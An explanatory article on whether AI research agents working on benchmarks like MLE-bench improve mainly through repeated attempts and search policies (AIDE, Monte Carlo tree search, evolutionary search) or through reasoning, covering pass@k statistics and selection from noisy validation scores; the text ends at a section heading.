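# Whether AI research agents rely on search over attempts or on reasoning

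## What research agents do and what "search" and "reasoning" mean here

An AI research agent is a language model and its surrounding software that carries out machine-learning experiments with little or no human help. It reads a description of a problem, writes code that trains a model on some data, runs the code, looks at the score and tries again. Such agents started with small data-science contests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, cites reports that agents now automate a large amount of the research inside the leading AI companies.

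An agent can reach a good score by search or by reasoning. Search means running many candidate solutions and keeping the one that does best. Reasoning, in the broad sense used here, means working out beforehand which candidate is worth running, based on knowledge of similar problems, a look at the data and earlier results. Most agents do some of both. The balance matters in practice because every run takes processor time, so the supply of processors limits how much agents can do far more if good results need hundreds of attempts than if they need five.

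### One agent run, step by step

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, once ran one to identify which aerial photographs contain a cactus. The scores and timings in the following account are invented. Entries were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a cactus gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0.

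The agent starts in a directory with a description of the task, a folder of labelled photographs and a folder of unlabelled ones. It reads the description, opens a few files to check their format, and writes a script that trains an image classifier on most of the labelled photographs (the training set) and scores it on the rest (the validation set). Six minutes later the script prints a validation AUC of 0.991. The score was still rising when training stopped, so the agent doubles the training time and gets 0.994. Next it swaps in a larger network already trained on everyday photographs. The script crashes because the graphics processor (GPU) has run out of memory. The agent reads the error message, feeds the images in smaller batches, and gets 0.9993. It tries several more variants, which do worse, and drops them. Before its time runs out, it submits a file of predictions for the unlabelled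 photographs.

The grader now compares the agent's predictions for the hidden test photographs with the true labels. During the run the agent saw neither these labels nor its test score, so it had to rely on validation scores alone. The attempt with the best validation score can differ from the one with the best test score, because when many candidates are scored on the same validation photographs, the winner's lead is partly luck. The selection gap is the difference in test score between the best attempt an agent made and the one it submitted. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if its agents had chosen their final solutions by test score instead of validation score, the share of runs that won a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points.

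The word "model" is ambiguous in the field because the classifier that the agent trains is also a model, but on its own it usually means the language model. The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the language model. How much it does varies a great deal. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested one arrangement in which the model can only write text. The scaffold summarises the data for the model, runs the script it sends back, and returns the error message if the script fails. In another arrangement, the model reads files, edits them and runs commands itself, and the scaffold does little more than keep the session open.

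An attempt is one candidate solution that the agent has written, run and scored. An agent run is the whole episode, from first reading the task to submission. A training run is one execution of model training, and a single attempt may contain several. For instance, a common way to get a steadier validation score is to split the labelled data into five parts, train five classifiers, each validated on a different part, and average their scores.

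### Experiment compute and inference compute

The processor time spent training and testing the cactus classifiers is usually called experiment compute, and the processor time spent on the language model's own reading, thinking and writing is called inference compute. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the two separate. Their agents may use a single H100, a data-centre GPU, for 40 hours of experiments per run. The tokens (word fragments) that the evaluated model generates do not count against that allowance and are limited only by a cap of 120 hours of wall-clock time.

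The two also differ in price. Brilliantov and colleagues estimated that a 24-hour run of their own agent, with the language model GLM 5.2, used about $12 worth of tokens, while renting the GPU for its experiments cost between $24 and $85, depending on the provider. Those were contest-sized experiments on one GPU. Research on frontier models uses far larger experiments, so each wasted attempt costs correspondingly more.

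### MLE-bench

Much of the evidence comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which packages 75 past Kaggle competitions, from classifying images and text to restoring damaged documents, each with its description, data, grading code and final human leaderboard. Where Kaggle had never released the test labels, the benchmark uses part of the labelled data as a new test set. An agent gets 24 hours per competition and, in the original experiments, a machine with one mid-range GPU. It can check whether its submission file has the right format, but the checker gives no score. The grader then places the submission on the human leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% in a contest with a thousand or more teams, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The main measure is the share of runs that earn any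 medal. One pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many papers test on a subset and repeat each run only a few times.

The best agent of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. By February 2026 the top entry on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* repository scored 77.8%, and in August *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported 70.2% for another system. These results come from different models, different scaffolds and often different hardware, so the rise alone does not show what caused it.

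Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of the cactus task, where 150 human teams share a perfect score, so an AUC of 0.99996 wins no medal. Brilliantov and colleagues found that four of the 30 tasks they used were faulty because the files given to the agent lacked necessary data or gave away the answers. They repaired these tasks before comparing their agent with other systems.

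The competitions are public, so a model may have read the winning solutions during training and may recall them instead of reasoning. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise where they came from, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.5% before, 8.4% after). This suggests that its medal rate did not depend on reciting solutions to contests it recognised. The result is weaker evidence against the use of general recipes learned from Kaggle, which GPT-4o could still apply to a disguised contest, and we can conclude little from it about later models.

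### Four things that "it relies on search" can mean

People who say that research agents rely on search may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The simplest form of search is repeated sampling, in which an outer program starts the agent many times from scratch and keeps the best result. The runs share no information. Chan and colleagues found that the share of competitions in which o1-preview earned a medal roughly doubled, from 16.9% with one run to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight runs counted.

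Alternatively, the scaffold itself may contain a search procedure. AIDE, which Weco AI built for Kaggle-style problems, first prompts the language model for a few drafts, then repeatedly prompts it to change the script with the best validation score or repair one that crashed. Toledo and colleagues describe such systems as having two main parts: a search policy, which picks the earlier attempt to build on, and a set of operators, the prompted steps (draft, debug, improve) that turn one script into the next. In this scaffold-directed search, the language model writes every script, but a fixed rule determines which script it works on.

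In agent-directed search, the model makes that decision too. Brilliantov and colleagues built such an agent, Malena, which works in one continuous session for the whole 24 hours. Its scaffold has no rules for when to refine an idea or abandon it. If the model stops early, the scaffold reports the time remaining and prompts it to continue. Malena may still try dozens of variants, and in that sense it searches as much as AIDE does.

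The fourth claim is that the agent finds good solutions by selecting among outcomes it cannot predict. It runs ten candidates because it cannot tell which will win, then picks the one with the best score. The alternative is an agent that can predict the results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome does not need to run it. They tested this ability by giving models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier scores from the same agent run, and asking them to predict the validation score. One reference point was the error of a crude forecast that the last score will repeat, and the other was the lowest error possible given random variation in training. On their fitted trend, models have closed half the gap between the two. *MLE-World* instead uses a separate model that learns to predict how experiments will turn out.

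Repeated sampling, scaffold-directed search and agent-directed search differ in what picks the next candidate. Selection among outcomes can play a large or small part in all three, and of these four, only selection is an alternative to reasoning.

### An agent that searches and reasons at once

Suppose an agent has a day to build a classifier that identifies birds from recordings of their song. Its first attempt gets 71% of the validation recordings right. It lists the errors, finds that most involve very short clips, and suspects that the silence its script adds to lengthen them is hurting accuracy. It predicts that looping the clips instead will gain about three percentage points, and the next attempt scores 74%. But accuracy on the training recordings is 99%, a sign that the network has memorised them. The agent mixes background noise into the training clips and reaches 78%. It doubts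 that a bigger network will help with so little data, but tries one because the test is quick, sees no gain and returns to the smaller one. By evening it has made twelve attempts, and it submits the best one.

The agent that produced those twelve scores was searching, since it tried many variants in one session and kept the best one. But it also had a reason for each step and often predicted the result. A second agent could draw changes at random from a list of standard tricks, keep whatever raised the score, and happen to produce the same twelve scripts in the same order. Its scores would be identical, but on the next task it would probably need many more attempts than the first agent to get as far.

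Real agent runs can look much like the first agent's day. Brilliantov and colleagues took 80 snapshots of Malena's code during one run on a competition to identify individual whales from photographs. Malena had settled on its overall design by the 17th snapshot and made targeted changes to that design over the remaining 63. In one note, it attributed the gap between its score of 0.663 and an attainable 0.722 to errors in recognising whales absent from the training data, but then chose to improve a different component first. Such notes suggest that reasoning guided its changes, but they cannot establish how much the reasoning contributed, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a change it would have made anyway.

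### Three tests that separate them

Controlled comparisons do better, and the published evidence allows three.

Some experiments change the search policy and keep the model fixed. Brilliantov and colleagues used the same language model, GPU and 24-hour limit throughout and varied the rule for choosing the next starting point: the latest attempt, the best-scoring one, one picked by a formula that also favours neglected attempts, or a fresh start each time. Toledo and colleagues had made a similar comparison a year earlier with older models. A large difference between rules would show that the organisation of the search matters. A tie would suggest that a more elaborate rule adds little, but it wouldn't show how much repeated attempts add, because every policy makes them.

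Another test varies the amount of thinking and holds the experiment budget fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn ran one model, Claude Opus 5.0, at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it acts, always with 40 GPU-hours. Any improvement comes from better use of the same budget. The budget needs to be in GPU time because, under a plain time limit, more thinking leaves less time for experiments. Brilliantov and colleagues saw this happen when they ran MLEvolve, a tree-search scaffold, with DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten tasks. The system completed 62.8 candidates per 24-hour run at medium effort and won medals in 25% of runs, but completed only 18.5 at maximum effort and won no medals.

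The last comparison is of how much experiment compute different models need to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn use a compute multiplier, which is the GPU time a human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. To keep programming skill out of the result, the model under test only proposes and interprets experiments, while a second AI system, the same for every model and every human expert, writes and runs the code. The multiplier therefore reflects the quality of the model's choices. Those choices may come from inference on the spot or from remembered know-how, and the multiplier counts both because either reduces the GPU time needed. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions, but it can still remember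 what tends to work on similar problems.

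## Repeated attempts and keeping the best one

Repeated sampling is the easiest kind of search to analyse. Basic probability is enough to calculate how fast the best of k independent attempts or agent runs improves as k grows, and how much of that improvement remains when a noisy validation score is used to choose among them.

### Why eight runs only doubled the medal rate

Suppose that an agent run on some competition wins a medal with probability p, and that separate runs are independent. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

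pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, this comes to 67% for five runs and 89% for ten.

On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one run to 34.1% with eight. If each run had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight runs would have produced at least one medal in 77% of competitions. Chan and colleagues found a similar shortfall for GPT-4o in the same scaffold, AIDE. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% with one run to 17.0% with six, but would have reached 42% if its chances had been equal across competitions.

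The shortfall arises because some competitions were much harder for the agent than others. Extra runs add very little where the agent nearly always or almost never wins a medal. As a crude example, an agent with an even chance of a medal in a third of the competitions and no chance in the rest would win medals in 17% of all the competitions with one run and 33% with eight, which is close to o1-preview's results. A hundred more runs would hardly help that agent. The real chances must vary more smoothly than that, but the measured figures show that they can't be close to equal across competitions.

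Six runs of GPT-4o did about as well as one run of o1-preview. Repeated sampling could therefore replace a stronger model, at six times the experiment compute, but only with a way to identify the winning run. The pass@k measure counts a success if any of the k runs wins a medal, which is checked against hidden test labels that a real contestant would not have. Someone who had to submit one of eight solutions without seeing the grades would sometimes pick the wrong one, so 34.1% is an upper limit on their medal rate.

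Chan and colleagues made 16 runs per competition with o1-preview and 36 with GPT-4o. To estimate the chance of winning at least one medal in k runs, they calculated, for each competition, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one medal. If c of n runs won a medal, that share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if one of 16 runs won a medal, half of all groups of eight include it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/16 into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 40%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

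### Hundreds and thousands of samples

Nobody has made thousands of day-long research runs on one task, but problems that take less compute per attempt show how the curve continues. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from language models on mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct, which is pass@k averaged over problems.

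Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising over many attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from public code repositories, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. However, the Pythia models solved none of the same problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Repeated attempts can only find solutions that the model produces reasonably often.

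These gains took far more samples than they would have if every fault were equally likely to be fixed. With a 15.9% chance per attempt on every fault, five attempts would have been enough to fix more than 56% of them, but it took 250 to reach 56%. Brown and colleagues found that the power law log(coverage) ≈ ak^b often describes how coverage grows with the number of samples k well, with a and b fitted to each model and task. Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in samples adds a roughly constant number of percentage points to coverage.

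Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is puzzling here, because the failure rate on any single problem should fall much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. They confirmed this exponential decline on individual problems, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to make models break their safety rules. The average failure rate falls more slowly because it combines problems of different difficulty. After many attempts the easier problems are solved, and the remaining failures are on problems where p is tiny.

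If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 11% after eight attempts. By comparison, a single problem with a success probability of 0.5 has a failure rate of 0.4% after eight. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general relationship: for large k, and under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems with success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The number of nearly impossible problems therefore determines how quickly the average falls. They also explained an exception, attacks on the model Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose success rate rose faster than any power law. These attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the average down.

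Research agents can make few attempts when each one takes a lot of computation. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) estimated that a conventional agent with one GPU can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on tasks that need heavy training. At that rate, 250 attempts would take between two weeks and eight months. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per fault with the cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But those costs cover only inference. If each attempt also trains a classifier for hours, five attempts add the cost of five training runs, which a cheaper language model doesn't reduce.

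### The expected best score

A medal is all or nothing, but most machine-learning experiments produce a numerical score, so a small improvement still counts. If the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the expected best of k attempts exceeds the average by τ times a factor that depends only on k: 0.56 for two attempts, 1.42 for eight, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The first eight attempts therefore add more to the expected best score than the next 92.

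The benefit of keeping the best attempt depends on τ, and repeated runs of the same agent differ more than one might expect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested three coding agents with two open-weight language models on one machine-learning task. Each of the six agent-model pairings ran 52 times with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 AUC, larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages (0.0095).

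Runs with the larger language model scored 0.0091 AUC higher on average. If scores are roughly normal and the best run is always identified correctly, keeping the best of three runs should raise the expected score by 0.85 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.0107, that gain is also 0.0091, so the best of three runs with the smaller model should match a single run with the larger one on average. The variation between runs also makes single-run comparisons unreliable. When one run of each model was compared, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

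The normal model is only a guide, since real scores have ceilings. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested repeated sampling on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agent had eight GPUs and started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. Its average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries it beat, was 54.7 after three hours, 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72 hours, so the last two days added about one point. When new attempts could build on earlier ones, as the next section describes, the same hardware reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. A version of that system with a single GPU reached 63.5 after 72 hours, close to the 65.2 that eight GPUs reached with independent attempts.

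The flattening in this experiment was sharper than the normal model predicts. One likely reason is that fresh attempts by the same language model resemble each other. If they all start from the same few familiar designs, extra attempts differ mostly by chance in implementation and training, and a much better-scoring design may rarely come up.

### Longer runs in 2024 and 2025

An agent can also continue a single run instead of starting again, but in 2024 this helped only a little. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours. Its medal count sometimes fell as the run went on, because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with one it wrongly rated higher.

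Adding GPUs did not help either. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences well within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. They also noticed that agents seldom considered how long their code would take to run. Agents of that generation could not turn more compute into better results, however useful search may be in theory.

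*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent with people over time as they replicated recent machine-learning papers from scratch, including the experiments. Graders scored the results against detailed rubrics. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours, in a scaffold that prevented it from stopping early.

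o1 was ahead at first, since it could write a lot of code quickly while the humans were presumably still reading. But its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans had overtaken it after 24 hours. On the three papers where the human work continued to 48 hours, the humans scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. Across all 20 papers in the benchmark, extending o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its average score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

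The human figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of three attempts per paper, while o1's is an average over three runs. By the reasoning above, the best of three equally good contestants would lie 0.85 standard deviations above their average. This difference affects the size of the human lead, but it does not explain why o1 stopped improving.

Starace and colleagues note that RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, had shown the same pattern of agents leading early and humans overtaking them later. An agent that stalls after an hour uses a long time budget better by restarting many times than by continuing, as long as something can identify the best of the short runs. This is easy on most RE-Bench tasks because the agent can call a function that returns its true score.

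Those results describe models that are now well out of date. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) covers 134 tasks, from scientific modelling to software engineering. Five newer models kept improving on average throughout its 12-hour runs, and the subsets tested for longer improved for up to 72 hours. One continuous run also outperformed independent restarts, whereas an agent that stalls early would be expected to do better with restarts. The agents in these tests can submit work to a hidden judge during the run and learn from its response, which makes a long run more useful than it is on MLE-bench.

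Average curves can hide how uneven later progress is. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 71 tasks from EdgeBench and a similar benchmark. Between the first and last intervals they measured, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. The later gains came from fewer and fewer cases, as with repeated runs.

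### Picking the winner from noisy scores

The results so far assume that the best attempt can be identified. This is realistic for some problems, because a proof checker or a set of unit tests can verify each answer. For others, such as mathematics word problems, the best attempt can be hard to identify. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing an answer to these problems, including taking the most common answer and using a separate model to rate each one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

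Machine-learning experiments fall in between. A validation score carries real information about quality, plus some luck. Let the true quality of attempts vary with standard deviation τ, as before, and let each validation score equal the true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. Three steps give the expected result of choosing the top validation score:

1. The validation scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), which is larger than τ because the errors add to the spread.
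2. The winner's validation score therefore lies above the average by √(τ² + σ²) times the best-of-k factor.
3. On average, only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead reflects true quality. The rest is luck and will not recur on new data.

Multiplying the lead by the fraction gives

expected true gain = τ²/√(τ² + σ²) × best-of-k factor

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, and τ and σ both equal one percentage point of accuracy. The best-of-ten factor is 1.54, so the top-scoring attempt's validation score will be about 2.18 points above average. Half of that lead is luck, so the true gain is 1.09 points. Selecting by true quality would gain 1.54 points, and matching that with the noisy score would take about 40 attempts.

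The table gives the expected gain over an average attempt, in units of τ.

| Attempts | Best attempt made | Attempt with the top validation score, when σ = τ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

Both columns rise, but the difference between them grows from 0.45 at ten attempts to 0.95 at 1,000. An agent that makes more attempts should therefore show a larger selection gap even if its validation procedure is no worse. Improving the validation procedure may also help more than making more attempts. Starting from ten attempts with σ = τ, doubling the number of attempts raises the true gain from 1.09 to 1.32, while halving the noise raises it to 1.38. Both changes require more resources, and reducing the noise takes more validation data or several training runs per attempt.

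The formula assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed. If all candidates share one validation set, some of the luck affects them equally and cancels when they are compared, which does not happen if each is scored on a different random split of the data. Bugs violate the formula's assumptions more seriously. A script that accidentally trains on its validation labels can report a perfect score, and any rule that takes the highest score will then pick it. The chance of at least one such bug increases with the number of attempts.

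### Noise or overfitting

Earlier agents often got worse on the hidden test as their searches went on. Researchers usually blamed overfitting, meaning that the agent had tuned its solutions so closely to the validation data that they worked less well on new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noisy evaluation instead. To test this, they had their scaffold, rather than the agent, score the solutions. They split the labelled data once, gave the agent 80% for training, and hid the labels of the rest. The scaffold scored every candidate on 10% of the data during the search and used the remaining 10% to choose the final submission.

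With this procedure, the average percentile rank rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72 hours. When agents instead made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, it went from 56.8 to 56.3. The difference is large, even though the hidden sets left the agent with a fifth less training data. After only three hours, the average was already 59.9 with the procedure and 43.4 without it. Gradual overfitting would be expected to open the gap over time, so this early difference fits better with unreliable scores.

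A second comparison tests for overfitting more directly. In each 72-hour run, the search used hundreds of GPU-hours to improve candidates based on their scores on one tenth of the data. If it had been overfitting to that tenth, its candidates should have scored well there and badly elsewhere. But the hidden-test results kept improving even when Hambardzumyan and colleagues used that same tenth to choose the final submission, and using the untouched tenth instead made little difference.

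This is good evidence that overfitting was not the main cause on these tasks. It is less clear which part of the new procedure helped, because it fixed the splits, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agent all at once. Plain error certainly caused some of the trouble. In one case, a bug in the agent's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score whatever the data, and that false score spoiled the rest of the search.

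Overfitting does happen when validation data are scarce. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. The agent could test each idea on data from six models, and researchers withheld a seventh model's results. Over 34 candidate methods, the average error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

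The contrast with Hambardzumyan and colleagues' result probably comes from how much an agent can learn from the validation score. A Kaggle dataset may have thousands of validation examples, and an agent that sees one summary score per attempt learns little about any of them, whereas with six models it has only six cases to satisfy.

### How much the wrong choice costs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent had a selection gap of about four percentile points even with hidden, consistent scoring. Brilliantov and colleagues measured a gap of 6.8 points when their agent made independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, and 1.9 points when it worked in one long session. They suggest that scores from a single session are easier to compare because the agent reuses the same validation code.

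Their test of parallel runs shows how imperfect selection can reduce the value of extra search. On 14 competitions, they compared one session of their agent with three independent sessions sharing a machine. The average percentile of the best submission made rose from 69.3 to 71.8. The average for the submission chosen rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, a difference within the margin of error, and the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. The three sessions had probably found slightly better solutions, but most of the benefit was lost in choosing among them.

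These gaps overstate what a better selection method could recover. Test scores also contain luck, so the attempt with the highest test score is partly a lucky one, and no method based on other data could have predicted that luck. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives an estimate of this effect. Its agents could submit several versions of their work, and the last one counted. On average, the best version beat the last by only 0.018 in reward. On two families of task, most of that difference was grading noise, and correcting for it reduced the loss to about 0.003.

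A follow-up experiment on 576 runs added snapshots taken partway through each run. Choosing the snapshot or submission with the best development score, instead of the last one, made no detectable difference to the hidden score. Submitting the latest version can therefore be reasonable when an agent improves one piece of work step by step, but there would be no reason to prefer the last of several independent attempts, since it is no more likely to be good than the first.

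Choosing the best attempt becomes the main problem when labels are scarce. Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, gave agents image-classification tasks with only a few labelled pictures per class and many unlabelled ones. The agents' best programs beat the strongest human-designed methods in 8 of 12 settings, but Lin and colleagues used the test labels to identify those programs. Choosing programs by the agent's own feedback score instead lowered accuracy by between 0 and 47 percentage points. The largest loss was on a task on grading eye disease, where the feedback came from a small labelled validation set. On the same task, choosing among human-designed methods without test labels also lowered accuracy, by 43 points.

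In some of these settings, the feedback score correlated negatively with test accuracy. The formula above cannot produce a negative correlation, since it treats the validation score as true quality plus unrelated error. When the correlation is negative, picking the top score from a larger pool tends to give a worse program. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to persist with stronger agents, and possibly to get worse, because those agents will generate more candidates to choose from.

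One remedy is to set aside some of the labels for choosing among the finished programs. Lin and colleagues compared training on all the labels with training on half and using the other half to compare the programs. On the eye-disease task, the even split raised final accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. It reduced accuracy on four of the six datasets, usually by less than eight points but in one case by 29, because the label-free scores already worked well for choosing programs and the split left fewer examples for training.

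## Tree search and evolutionary search over programs

Independent attempts cannot build on earlier results. Most research scaffolds therefore have the model write new scripts from earlier ones, and a search policy selects which earlier script to build on next. The common families of policy are greedy search, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search.

### Greedy search in AIDE

Older software for automating machine learning searched a menu of settings and network designs that a person had specified in advance. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, had a language model search over whole programs instead. AIDE stores every script in a tree, where a script's children are the new versions that the model made from it. Each round has four steps:

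1. A fixed rule picks a script to work on, or calls for a new one.
2. The scaffold sends the model that script, a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, and basic facts about the data.
3. The model writes a brief plan and a complete new script.
4. The scaffold runs the script and adds it to the tree with its validation score or error message.

When time runs out, AIDE submits the script with the best validation score.

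Under the rule in step 1, AIDE first requests drafts until the tree holds a preset number of them. After that, if a script has crashed and has repair attempts left, AIDE prompts the model to debug it. Otherwise, it prompts the model to improve the best-scoring script. Each improvement must make exactly one change, such as using a different optimiser, so that the new score reflects the effect of that change.

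Suppose the preset number is three. Two drafts score 0.81 and 0.84, and the third crashes. The model repairs the crashed draft, which then scores 0.79. AIDE moves on to the 0.84 script. The first change gives 0.83, so the 0.84 script is still the best, and the model tries a different change to it, which gives 0.86. AIDE then works on the 0.86 script. The search is greedy in that it never goes back to the 0.81 draft, even if that design could have reached 0.90 after a few changes.

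AIDE did well for its time. In Chan and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on MLE-bench, it won medals in 8.7% of competitions, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB. In those two scaffolds, the model chooses its own next action and adds to a single log. AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions about equally often (54.9% and 52.0%), so AIDE's lead over OpenHands came mainly from better solutions.

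### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through programs that play Go, spends some of its attempts on branches that look worse but have had few tries. In the version that Toledo and colleagues built, the search starts at the root of the tree and moves down one level at a time, always to the child with the highest UCT value (upper confidence bound for trees). For a script v with parent u,

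UCT(v) = Q(v) + c × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Q(v) is the average score of v and all scripts built from it, scaled so that the worst score so far is 0 and the best is 1. N(v) is the number of scored scripts in that branch, including v, and N(u) is the same count for the parent. The constant c, usually 0.25 in these experiments, sets how strongly the search favours less-explored branches. When the search reaches a script with no children, the model writes five new versions of it. The scaffold runs them all and updates the averages and counts back up to the root. The search uses the validation score to judge each script, whereas Go programs often judge a position by playing random games from it to the end.

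For example, suppose a script has five children. Child A averages 0.80 over six scripts (itself and five newer versions), child B scored 0.70 and has no newer versions, and the other three scored below 0.5. The parent's count, including itself, is 11.

- A: 0.80 + 0.25 × √(ln 11 / 6) = 0.96
- B: 0.70 + 0.25 × √(ln 11 / 1) = 1.09

The search picks B, although B's average is lower than A's. If B's five new versions average 0.58, B's average falls to 0.60 and its UCT value to 0.77. A's UCT value is now 0.97, so the search picks A next. With c set to zero, the search would have picked A instead of B from the start.

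### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scripts instead of a tree. In Toledo and colleagues' version, a script's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so three scripts with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. The model then either improves one parent or combines two, which is called crossover. The crossover prompt contains both scripts and instructions to write a plan that merges their strengths. For instance, one script might clean the data well while the other has a better network. The new scripts replace the worst ones, so the population stays the same size.

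Like Monte Carlo tree search, this policy can keep a weaker script in the search for a while. It also allows two lines of work to rejoin, which cannot happen in a tree.

### Better operators helped more than a better search policy

AIDE combines one search policy with one set of operators, so its results alone cannot show which of the two matters. Toledo and colleagues varied them separately on MLE-bench Lite, which contains 22 of the less complex competitions in MLE-bench. Their main experiments used the language model DeepSeek R1, with one H200 GPU and 24 hours per run.

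They began by keeping AIDE's operators and changing the search policy. Monte Carlo tree search with c at 0, 0.25 and 0.75 gave nearly the same medal rate each time, and evolutionary search brought no gain either. Next they kept the greedy policy and replaced the operators, and the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. With the new operators, the search policy made some difference too, and Monte Carlo tree search reached 47.7%. So of their headline rise, from 39.6% to 47.7%, about six points came from the operators and two from the search policy. (Their two figures for the starting point differ slightly.)

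The new operators differed from AIDE's in three ways. First, the prompts asked for simple ideas until a script had several children, and then for more advanced ones. Second, the summary of earlier attempts was more selective. When drafting or improving, the model saw only the other children of the same script, which encouraged it to try something different. When debugging, it saw the whole history of repairs, so that it would not undo and redo the same fix. Turning off AIDE's own summary had barely changed the medal rate. Third, the prompts told the model to think in a structured way before answering, which roughly doubled the number of tokens it wrote.

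This is some evidence for reasoning over search, because the model reasoned more at each step while the rule for choosing scripts stayed the same. But the new operators included all three changes, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the extra reasoning contributed.

The two-point gain from Monte Carlo tree search also depends on the model and on which medals are counted. With OpenAI's o3 in place of R1, greedy and Monte Carlo search won medals about equally often. With R1, greedy search was slightly ahead on gold medals, at 27% against 25.7%.

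Ordinary software engineering may have mattered more than the new operators or the new search policy. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 45.9% of runs in Toledo and colleagues' software environment, against 35.2% in the original MLE-bench tests. That rise is larger than the operators and search policy achieved together, though the later tests also used a faster GPU. A greedy agent using o3 at high reasoning effort reached 55.0% after further work on the environment.

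### Greedy search and misleading scores

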